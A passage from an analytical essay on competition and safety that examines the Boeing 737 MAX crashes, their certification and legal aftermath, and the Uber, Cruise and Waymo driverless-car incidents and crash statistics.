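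The committee's chapter on production pressure also discusses the programme's countdown clock. After the first flight, in January 2016, Boeing rewarded Teal with company shares, partly for keeping the programme on schedule. The clock and the bonus show that managers cared about dates, but projects with no rival often have both. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) does attribute the pressure to competition with the A320neo, but in the same press release the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, also blamed the need to "deliver profits for Wall Street".

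### "An addition to Speed Trim"

The 737 already had a function called Speed Trim, which also moved the stabilizer automatically. In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. According to an email summarising the meeting, if they emphasised that MCAS was new, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep calling it MCAS inside the company but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim. An entry in a company database gave the reason as cost, since every new "buzzword" meant changes to manuals and training for both Boeing and its customers.

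Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly named the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines, and had explicitly called it new. Some of this is clearly true. In July 2014, for example, Boeing gave Southwest a presentation with two slides about MCAS. It was also technically correct to describe MCAS as part of the speed trim system. No senior manager attended the 2013 meeting.

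But knowing that MCAS existed did not mean that the FAA understood what it did. After the crashes the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign or regional aviation authorities. The panel found that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another. Boeing had also failed to update some certification documents after the redesign. The file on the MAX contained 88 "issue papers", which record questions that need special attention, but none was about MCAS. The panel thought a paper on MCAS would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose.

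On the morning of 30 March 2016, Boeing managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS. About three hours later, Forkner emailed the FAA asking to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". That had been a fair description of the old version. The FAA official who handled the request did not know about the redesign and approved the removal.

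The committee also could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign, so the timing does not prove deception. Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the crashes, said the company had wanted to give pilots only the information they needed to fly the aircraft. The committee's staff wrote that it was difficult to know whether Boeing had meant to deceive or had merely shown poor judgement.

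In 2015 the FAA believed that several other systems on the MAX would require simulator training. In August 2016 it provisionally settled on Level B training, which does not require a simulator. In 2017 Forkner persuaded one airline to drop its own plan for simulator sessions, and he later boasted that such efforts had saved Boeing "a sick amount" of money.

The 2013 meeting is the best evidence that the training promise affected what Boeing told people about MCAS. Its records include references to costs for Boeing and airlines, but none to Airbus. Competition may still have made those costs matter so much, but a manufacturer with no rival would also have wanted to avoid rewriting its manuals.

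### Approving a changed version of a 1967 aircraft

Boeing asked the FAA to amend the certificate the agency had first issued for the 737 in 1967, instead of applying for approval of the MAX as a new aircraft. Manufacturers may do this when they modify an existing design. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, changed parts and the areas they affect must meet current safety standards, but the rest of the aircraft can meet older ones. The manufacturer can also ask for an exception if meeting a current standard would be impractical or would add little to safety.

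Boeing listed 201 significant differences between the MAX and the 737 NG. One of the exceptions it wanted was to the current rule on cockpit warnings, which the 737's existing warnings did not meet. Since 1982 most new airliners have had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first, but the 737 did not have one.

In a June 2012 presentation, Boeing employees warned that full compliance would bring "considerable program cost and schedule risk" and significantly affect pilot training. They proposed to argue that the cost was disproportionate to the safety gain, and asked the company's finance staff for help on "how to structure our cost story". The FAA accepted the argument. Some experts think a modern warning system might have reduced the confusion in the cockpits of the two aircraft that crashed.

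The rule lets manufacturers weigh cost against safety. But Boeing had a reason to overstate the cost, and the FAA depended heavily on Boeing for the figures.

It is disputed whether the MAX would have been safer if Boeing had certified it as a new aircraft. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary asked a wide range of people in aviation, and reported that all the experts said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this conclusion was "utterly incorrect", because the aircraft had not had to meet many safety rules introduced since 1967. The engineer seems to be right about cockpit warnings, at least, since a new aircraft would have had to meet the current rule. It is less certain that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have fixed MCAS. The international panel found that reviewing changes one at a time could miss their combined effect, but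 a full review might not have caught the system's reliance on a single sensor if nobody had challenged Boeing's safety rating.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA does not have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, and manufacturers know their own designs better than anyone. It has therefore delegated certification work to manufacturers' employees for more than 50 years. In 2005, despite the criticism that followed the DC-10 crash near Paris, it set up a programme that widened the range of work it could delegate.

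The FAA was supposed to delegate routine, low-risk matters and keep new or critical ones for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA had at first decided to keep approval of the stabilizer's safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but it delegated that to Boeing too in December 2016, three months before it certified the aircraft.

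Boeing paid the employees who did this work, and their loyalties could conflict. In a company survey in November 2016, 39% of them said they had experienced "undue pressure". One such employee had approved the plan to describe MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim. Another, the engineer who asked about the single sensor in 2015, raised the question only inside Boeing because no rule required anyone to pass it on to the FAA.

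There are also serious arguments for delegation. Regulators in other countries use it too, and US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the programme was in full operation. Competition with Airbus did not create the programme, since the FAA had widened it five years before Airbus launched the A320neo. But delegation left many of the checks on the MAX to employees of a company that stood to lose sales if they asked for more work.

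## The 737 MAX crashes and the dispute over their cause, 2018 to 2026

The day before the first 737 MAX crash, a mechanic in Bali, Indonesia, fitted a reconditioned angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, to Jakarta, and MCAS, the software that lowered the nose when it detected a high angle, began pushing the aircraft down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised the problem and told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the captain then noted several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that the crew had saved the flight by cutting power to the stabilizer.

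On 29 October 2018 a different crew, without that information, took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft hit the Java Sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after it left Addis Ababa, and MCAS again lowered the nose. The pilots cut the power to the stabilizer, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabilizer by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS activated again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people.

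### Nineteen weeks between the crashes

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, the kind of binding order that McDonnell Douglas had avoided after a DC-10 lost a door near Windsor. The directive only reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer. It did not mention MCAS or require any change to the software. Boeing told airlines about MCAS a few days later. At a meeting with American Airlines' pilots' union on 27 November, a Boeing official called MCAS "just a little bit of software" and guessed that a fix would take about six weeks.

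FAA staff completed a risk analysis on 3 December, FlightGlobal reports. They estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime. The committee puts that lifetime at 30 years and the predicted deaths at more than 2,900. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the lifetime at about 45 years.

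The forecast of fifteen crashes was a weaker reason to ground the aircraft than it sounds, because it covered decades of flying by a fleet that mostly did not exist yet. If each of the 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, that meant about one crash for every 9,400 years flown by a single aircraft. The FAA expected Boeing to fix MCAS by July 2019, and until then an average of about 400 aircraft would be in service. On these figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was roughly 2 or 3%.

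For that estimate, the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly if MCAS activated by mistake. The evidence for this was poor. On the two Lion Air flights where MCAS misfired, one crew crashed and the other needed a third pilot's help. Two flights are a tiny sample, but if the FAA had assumed that half of all crews would fail, the same method would have predicted about one more crash before July.

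An FAA representative quoted in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* said that risk analyses like the one the agency made of the 737 MAX in December 2018 often overstate the danger. The FAA never told the committee which of its senior officials had known about that analysis. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, said he was unfamiliar with the details. In February 2019, he and his colleagues described the Lion Air crash to congressional leaders as a "one-off". According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, a National Academies of Sciences panel later reviewed the FAA's method and recommended 13 changes, but the agency declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the panel.

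Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. A voluntary grounding would have stopped those deliveries while Airbus continued its own, so Boeing had a commercial reason to avoid one. But there is no record of anyone giving that reason. Bahrami defended the decision to keep the MAX flying by saying that the design relied on pilots to step in, which was also Boeing's view. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

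### Pilots, mechanics or the aircraft

In October 2019, Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors. These included flaws in the design and certification of MCAS, but also the badly calibrated sensor, the incomplete log and the crew's handling of the emergency. Lion Air's mechanic had supplied photographs to prove he had tested the sensor correctly, but they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the licence of the Florida company that had reconditioned the sensor.

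Ethiopia's final report, in December 2022, blamed MCAS and said the sensor failed because of an electrical fault present since the aircraft was built. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but thought a bird had probably hit the sensor. It also said that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that the Ethiopian report had paid too little attention to the pilots' performance.

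Critics of the pilots have some evidence. Thomas (2020), in *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?*, cites training records suggesting that Lion Air's co-pilot did not understand stalls. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airspace from 2007 to 2016. The Ethiopian co-pilot had only 207 hours on the 737. However, both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on it, the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500, and experienced American pilots had praised Ethiopian Airlines' training. The two airlines were very different, yet both lost new aircraft in the same way within five months, so the most likely common cause is the aircraft.

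Boeing had made the pilots its only protection against a false sensor reading, so their mistakes do not excuse the design, even though better pilots or mechanics might well have prevented either crash. Boeing also knew that a cockpit alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAXs, but it kept delivering the aircraft without telling the FAA or airlines. A working alert might have led Lion Air's mechanics to the faulty sensor after the flight from Bali.

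### Did Boeing run out of time?

The committee put production pressure first among its five themes, and attributed it to the "tremendous financial pressure" of competing with the A320neo. Thomas, an aviation journalist, calls this the report's most glaring error. By his count, the MAX took five years, longer than any other Boeing aircraft derived from an existing model. The 747 took three years and the 777 three and a half, though both were new designs. He argues that the new engines set the pace of the programme, so Boeing's engineers had plenty of time for the rest. He adds that Boeing's annual profit rose from about $3.3 billion when it launched the MAX to just over $5 billion when the aircraft first flew.

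The point about time is largely convincing. When a Boeing engineer questioned the use of a single sensor in December 2015, certification was still 15 months away, so Boeing could have made the software compare both sensors.

There are signs, though, that Boeing economised on testing. In 2012, to save money, it cut 2,000 hours from the programme's regression testing, which checks that a change has not broken something that used to work. After making MCAS more powerful in 2016, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed. It told the FAA in December 2018 that the rules had not required a repeat, and the FAA's review found no violation.

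The point about profit is weaker, because competitive pressure depends on what a firm expects to lose, and a very profitable firm has a lot to lose. Record profits fit better with Lazonick's explanation, which blames Boeing's payouts to shareholders, since Boeing could have afforded a safer aircraft. But payouts don't explain the single sensor well either, because using the second one would have cost little.

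Competition seems to have influenced the MAX mainly through two early commitments by Boeing, the decision to put new engines on the existing 737 and the promise that pilots would need no simulator training. An extra year would not have changed either. The training promise gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. It may also have discouraged Boeing from having MCAS compare the sensors, since MCAS would have had to switch itself off when they disagreed, and pilots might have needed training on that. This second effect is conjecture. The reason Boeing's engineers recorded for omitting the comparison was that they expected pilots to cope.

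The evidence of schedule pressure is clearer in the factory than in the design office. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 plant in Renton, near Seattle, warned the head of the 737 programme that the push to raise output was damaging quality. Pierson later testified that he said the military would have stopped production and was told, "The military is not a profit-making organization." His warning is only weakly connected to the crashes, because the faulty Lion Air sensor was a replacement part and the NTSB rejected Ethiopia's theory of a manufacturing fault.

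### How far Airbus explains the crashes

Competition from the A320neo led Boeing to build the MAX, and Boeing's promise that pilots would need little new training then weakened a safeguard, the pilots' knowledge of the plane. The Lion Air pilots could not have looked up MCAS, because Boeing had removed it from their manual. This probably contributed to the first crash, but less to the second, since MCAS had been in the news for months by then. MCAS's reliance on a single sensor contributed to both crashes, but no document connects that design to competition with Airbus.

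Without the A320neo, Boeing would probably have continued with the older 737 until it had a new aircraft ready, and neither crash would have happened as it did. But a new aircraft could have had its own faults. Boeing designed the 787 from scratch, and the FAA grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires, in which nobody died. The NTSB's investigation found inadequate testing, flawed assumptions and lax oversight, and the committee later found similar problems with the MAX.

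Of the airliner cases, the MAX is still the best evidence that competition can contribute to deaths.

### What Boeing paid

The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost more than $18 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines and higher production costs. Boeing's deliveries fell from 806 aircraft in 2018 to 380 in 2019, while Airbus's rose from 800 to 863.

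The criminal case was narrower than the public dispute. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States because two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. It did not charge the company over the aircraft's design. Boeing admitted the facts and signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years.

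On 5 January 2024, two days before that period ended, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Renton had removed the plug to make a repair, and that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. Pierson had warned about this sort of quality failure. In May 2024 the department declared that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent fraud.

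Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024, partly because it would have let Boeing veto the government's choice of an independent monitor. In May 2025 the Justice Department offered a non-prosecution agreement instead. Less than a quarter of the agreement's $1.1 billion was a fine, according to FlightGlobal's breakdown, although the full amount is often described as a penalty.

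| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | none |
| Boeing's own compliance work | none | $455 million |
| Total | about $2.5 billion | about $1.1 billion |

Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge against Boeing on 6 November 2025. Boeing's agreement with the prosecutors had replaced the independent monitor with a consultant chosen by the company. In the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), O'Connor agreed with the families who objected that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability". But he held that a judge cannot refuse to dismiss a case merely because he disagrees with the prosecutors.

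The families lost their appeal on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) found that the department had consulted them properly, and that the court had no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. The court declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

Civil claims continue. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. The same award for each of the 346 victims would total about $10 billion, but most families have settled for undisclosed sums.

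### Would this deter another firm?

The two fines total $487 million. By Aboulafia's estimates, Boeing saved about $7 billion by re-engining the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, so the fines alone would not deter a firm facing the same choice. The grounding cost far more, but a firm deciding in advance would multiply that cost by the probability of a grounding.

Suppose a disaster of this kind costs $20 billion, and a promise that pilots won't need simulator training is worth $1 million per aircraft, the size of Southwest's rebate. The promise would be worth $4.8 billion over 4,800 aircraft. Boeing would give it up only if it thought doing so would reduce the chance of disaster by at least 24 percentage points. The promise was probably worth less, since few airlines are known to have had such a rebate clause, but even at a quarter of that value the reduction would have to be at least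 6 points.

Even a tiny reduction in risk would have justified comparing two sensors that were already on the aircraft. Boeing did not do this because its engineers thought the danger was under control, and a larger fine would not have corrected that belief.

Individual managers had even less to fear. Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, was the only person prosecuted, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Muilenburg, the chief executive, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

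Customers have also kept buying from Boeing. It had delivered 524 aircraft by the end of October 2026, and its 165 orders that month were its highest October total since 1997, according to Orient Aviation's *Boeing records strongest order numbers for October in 30 years* (2026). All but 15 of those orders were for the MAX. Airbus had delivered about 710 aircraft by the end of November, according to Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026). If Boeing kept up its average pace in November, it made about 45% of the two firms' deliveries in the first 11 months of 2026, compared with half in 2018. An airline that distrusts Boeing has only one other large supplier, and Airbus needs a record December to meet its 2026 delivery target.

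Congress tried to address the mistaken beliefs directly in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move an aircraft's controls without a command from the pilots, and how it might fail. The FAA must check a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before it delegates approval of a critical design feature. It must also individually approve the manufacturer's employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. If these rules had applied in 2016, someone outside Boeing would probably have questioned its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

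The law also barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern cockpit warning system after December 2022. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline. One was the MAX 10, which Boeing designed to compete with the larger A321neo, and Boeing's chief executive said the company might cancel it if Congress kept the deadline. Boeing argued that it would be safer for pilots to have the same warnings in every MAX. In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for both versions but required Boeing to add an extra check on the angle of attack to the whole MAX fleet.

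## The race to deploy driverless cars, 2015 to 2026

Software does all the driving in a driverless car, whereas on the 737 MAX it moved one part of the tail in rare conditions. Much of the driving software consists of machine-learning models that identify what the sensors detect. No US federal agency has to certify this software before a company puts it on public roads.

Google began work on driverless cars in 2009 and turned the project into a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. The ride-hailing company Uber set up its own unit in 2015, and General Motors bought Cruise, a San Francisco start-up, in 2016. Losing the race threatened Uber most, because a rival that did not have to pay drivers could undercut its fares everywhere. Levine and Somerville reported from a 2018 trade-secrets trial that Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, saw self-driving cars as essential to the company's survival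 and resented trailing Waymo. CBS News quotes a text message to Kalanick from the engineer Anthony Levandowski about the need to "take all the shortcuts we can find".

### How Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian

An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with one employee at the wheel, hit her at 39 mph. She was the first pedestrian to die in a crash with a self-driving car. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account.

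Uber's software sorted each object it detected into a class, such as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from what objects of that class usually do. But whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
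|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switching between vehicle and other | switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | into the car's path |

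The sensors had therefore detected her in plenty of time, but the software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before it happened. The car was then about 75 feet away and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and at that rate the car needed nearly 90 feet to stop.

Uber had also programmed the car to do nothing for one second in such an emergency, because the system often detected emergencies that weren't real and sudden braking could cause a crash. If the car could no longer avoid a collision after that second, it would slow gently and sound an alarm, but would not brake hard to soften the impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

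The Volvo had its own automatic emergency brakes, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car could not choose between conflicting commands to brake. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car's brakes prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But a British research centre's track test also found that the standard car would have avoided a dummy or slowed sharply.

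Both kinds of emergency braking were unavailable, so only the employee could brake in an emergency. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had been looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time. But people are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and Uber did little to make up for this. It seldom checked the video of its operators, even though it had caught 18 of them breaking its phone policy in less than a year. Like Boeing with its pilots, Uber relied on human attention as the last safeguard without good evidence that people could provide it.

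Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two operators, one to watch the road and one to record what the software did. Uber gave both jobs to one person about five months before the crash. Its self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing.

### What is known about the pressure on Uber

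Uber was far behind by then. *Uber's self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash* (Wakabayshi, 2018) reports that Waymo's cars had averaged nearly 5,600 miles in California before a driver had to take over, while Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. The two firms drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but neither difference is likely to explain a 400-fold gap. Uber still planned to open a driverless service in Arizona by that December (Fortune, 2018).

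Kalanick had left in 2017, and managers of Uber's self-driving unit feared that his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, would close it. Seven current and former employees told Business Insider about pressure to catch up with competitors and to give Khosrowshahi a smooth demonstration ride. In November 2017 a product document set a limit of one "bad experience" per ride for a public demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve on its own. They said this was for safety, because sudden reactions to false alarms could startle other drivers. One employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. The timing suggests that the planned demonstration may have influenced the decision, but the engineers' safety concern was real.

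There is better evidence on why Uber stopped using a second operator. Uber told the NTSB that using one operator allowed it to run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the recording work easier. Business Insider's sources said the point was to log more miles without hiring more people. The industry treated miles driven as a measure of progress, and some staff received bonuses for reaching milestones. Uber later admitted that its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024) also cites a study of the crash that found undue pressure to deliver a working system.

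Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, who ran operations for Uber's self-driving trucks, wrote to warn managers that a car had been damaged "nearly every other day" in February, according to Fortune (2018). Uber recorded only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. Miller was probably also counting scrapes and crashes under manual control.

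The unit was in danger of closing in large part because Waymo was ahead, so rivalry contributed to the hurry even if the managers were mainly thinking of their own jobs. But no document shows that Uber removed the second operator in response to something Waymo did. On the first of the four questions, the evidence is stronger than for the DC-10 and weaker than for the 737 MAX. The answer to each of the next two is clearly yes, since Uber removed safeguards and the NTSB found that their absence contributed to Herzberg's death.

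Whether she would have died without the rivalry depends on what Uber would have done with more time, and its later changes are unusually direct evidence of that. In Uber's simulation, the software it had by September 2018 recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. When tests resumed that December, Uber had put the second operator back, removed the one-second pause and made its radar compatible with Volvo's brakes. Adding the missing safeguards would therefore have meant a delay of roughly six to nine months. A company with no rival would still have wanted to stop paying drivers, but it could have waited that long.

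### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco

Cruise went further than Uber by running a taxi service with nobody at the wheel. On the night of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian crossing against the signal stopped in front of a Nissan with a human driver. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise car, which struck her at almost 19 mph, ran over her with its front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

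Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the crash from a technical review that Cruise had commissioned. The software tracked the pedestrian until the Nissan hit her, then lost her, although one of the car's cameras had her legs in view the whole time. It mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, and Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after a side collision. The car might have gone on for 100 feet if her body had not made a wheel spin, which the software registered as a fault.

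Cruise wrote in its public statement that the car "unavoidably struck her". Koopman disagrees, because the review showed that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. But the car had 0.78 seconds to respond, which is less than most human drivers need. The first impact is poor evidence that the car was worse than a person, although a careful driver might have slowed on seeing someone stranded in the next lane. The dragging is much better evidence, because even the reviewers Cruise hired accepted that an alert human would have stopped to find out what had happened.

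### What Cruise told regulators

By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. Cruise's staff then met federal and state regulators and played them a 45-second video that showed it, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Luu, who published detailed notes on the company's legal review, writes that safety and engineering staff afterwards asked whether to ground the fleet, and the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and his chief operating officer said no. Luu adds that Cruise's first written report to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, left out the dragging. The second report, nine days after the crash, also omitted it because nobody had told the paralegal who filed the report to add it.

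California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and Cruise soon stopped driverless service everywhere. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people for its review, which Cruise (2024) filed with the state's utilities commission. The review concluded that Cruise's leaders omitted important facts because they were so intent on correcting reports that their car had caused the accident. It also found that they had meant to disclose the dragging by letting the video "speak for itself". Some evidence supports this finding. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day and showed it to the city's police and fire departments without interruption.

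Quinn Emanuel's review has serious limits. The firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators or assess the cars' safety. Smith (2024) points out that the review also omits GM's internal discussions. The review was therefore unlikely to uncover pressure from a rival, so the lack of any mention of it is weak evidence that there was none.

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated its smaller competitor Lyft, which is some evidence of competitive pressure. This ambition probably made Cruise expand faster, but nobody has shown that it affected how the software tracked pedestrians or when a car pulled over. San Francisco officials had complained for months about stalled robotaxis blocking streets and fire engines, so Cruise also had a reason unrelated to Waymo to clear the road quickly. Cruise's silence towards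 regulators weakened a safeguard only after the woman had been hurt, but it put other people at risk for the three weeks the fleet kept running.

### Waymo's slower expansion and its crash rates

Waymo first opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020, eleven years after Google started developing driverless cars. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. They counted Waymo's crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that NHTSA requires. For human drivers, they used police records and traffic estimates, adjusted for where Waymo's cars drove and for injuries not reported to the police. Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers did, and 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. There were so few of these serious crashes that the true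 reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

The study was written mostly by Waymo employees, and its result depends partly on an adjustment for unreported crashes. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. But the gap is large, and only very big errors of this kind would close it.

Death rates are harder to compare because deaths are so rare. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is about e^(−*rn*), which falls below 5% once *rn* exceeds 3. The US has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need to drive some 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo had driven 127 million by September 2025.

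Waymo has also made mistakes. Its cars, like Cruise's, got in the way of emergency crews, according to a former NHTSA safety adviser's article in IEEE Spectrum, *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district had asked the company to keep its cars off the roads while children were getting on and off buses, but Waymo declined. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

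### Did caution pay?

Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. It had spent about $2.5 billion without getting close to a reliable car, according to Efrati's *Infighting, 'Busywork,' Missed Warnings*. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion, citing an increasingly competitive market and the time and money needed to expand.

In February 2026, Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion and was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and began removing the employee from some cars in January 2026. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide each had more than 1,000 robotaxis by early 2026.

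Waymo, the more cautious American firm, has done far better than Uber and Cruise, which hurried, but caution may not be the main reason. Waymo started first, and its parent company, Alphabet, could pay for years of losses. A firm in the lead has less reason to hurry, whereas Uber's managers thought they had to show progress or be shut down. Waymo did gain directly from Cruise's mistake. In August 2023 California allowed both firms to charge for rides at all hours in San Francisco, and by the end of October Waymo had lost its main competitor there.

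It could gain in this way because California required a permit that the state could take away. The suspension ended Cruise's business in the state within a day. Cruise's later penalties for its incomplete reports, including a $500,000 fine in a criminal case, came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial compared with GM's investment.

Arizona had no comparable system in 2018. California had stopped Uber's tests in December 2016 because Uber refused to apply for a permit, and Arizona's governor publicly invited the company to his state instead. Uber could test there without applying, and the governor suspended its tests only after Herzberg's death. States can compete for companies as companies compete for customers. The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash.

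NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving since June 2021. Companies write these reports themselves and can leave out details, as Cruise did, but a false report can lead to prosecution. The reports also made Waymo's comparison with human drivers possible. They are less useful for comparing robotaxi companies with each other, because NHTSA does not require companies to publish the miles they drive, and Tesla has asked the agency to withhold the descriptions Tesla gives of each crash. Passengers therefore cannot easily tell whether a Waymo or a Tesla is safer, so Tesla has less to gain from being careful.

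## What statistical studies show about competition and safety

Waymo's comparison with human drivers was informative because it counted miles driven without a crash as well as crashes. A history of disasters leaves out the cases where nothing went wrong. Investigators and courts examined the Comet, the Pinto and the 737 MAX because people had died, so these cases are a poor sample for judging whether competition lowers safety in general.

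Suppose that companies launch 100 new products, 80 of them against a close rival, and that 5% of launches end in disaster with or without a rival. Four of the five disasters will then have happened during a race, although racing made no difference. We can see that only if we also count the 95 launches that didn't end in disaster. Lockheed's L-1011 never crashed because of a cargo door, and the vaccine makers of 2020 raced without abandoning their large trials, but few people write books about such cases. A list compiled to illustrate the dangers of racing will also leave out failures that happened without a commercial rival, like the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*.

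Statistical studies include safe outcomes as well as failures. But they usually measure something less severe than a disaster, and they rarely have data on what a firm feared from its rivals.

### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the US government controlled which routes an airline could fly and what it could charge. Congress then removed most of those controls, so airlines had to compete on price. The FAA kept its authority over safety, but critics feared that struggling airlines would cut spending on maintenance.

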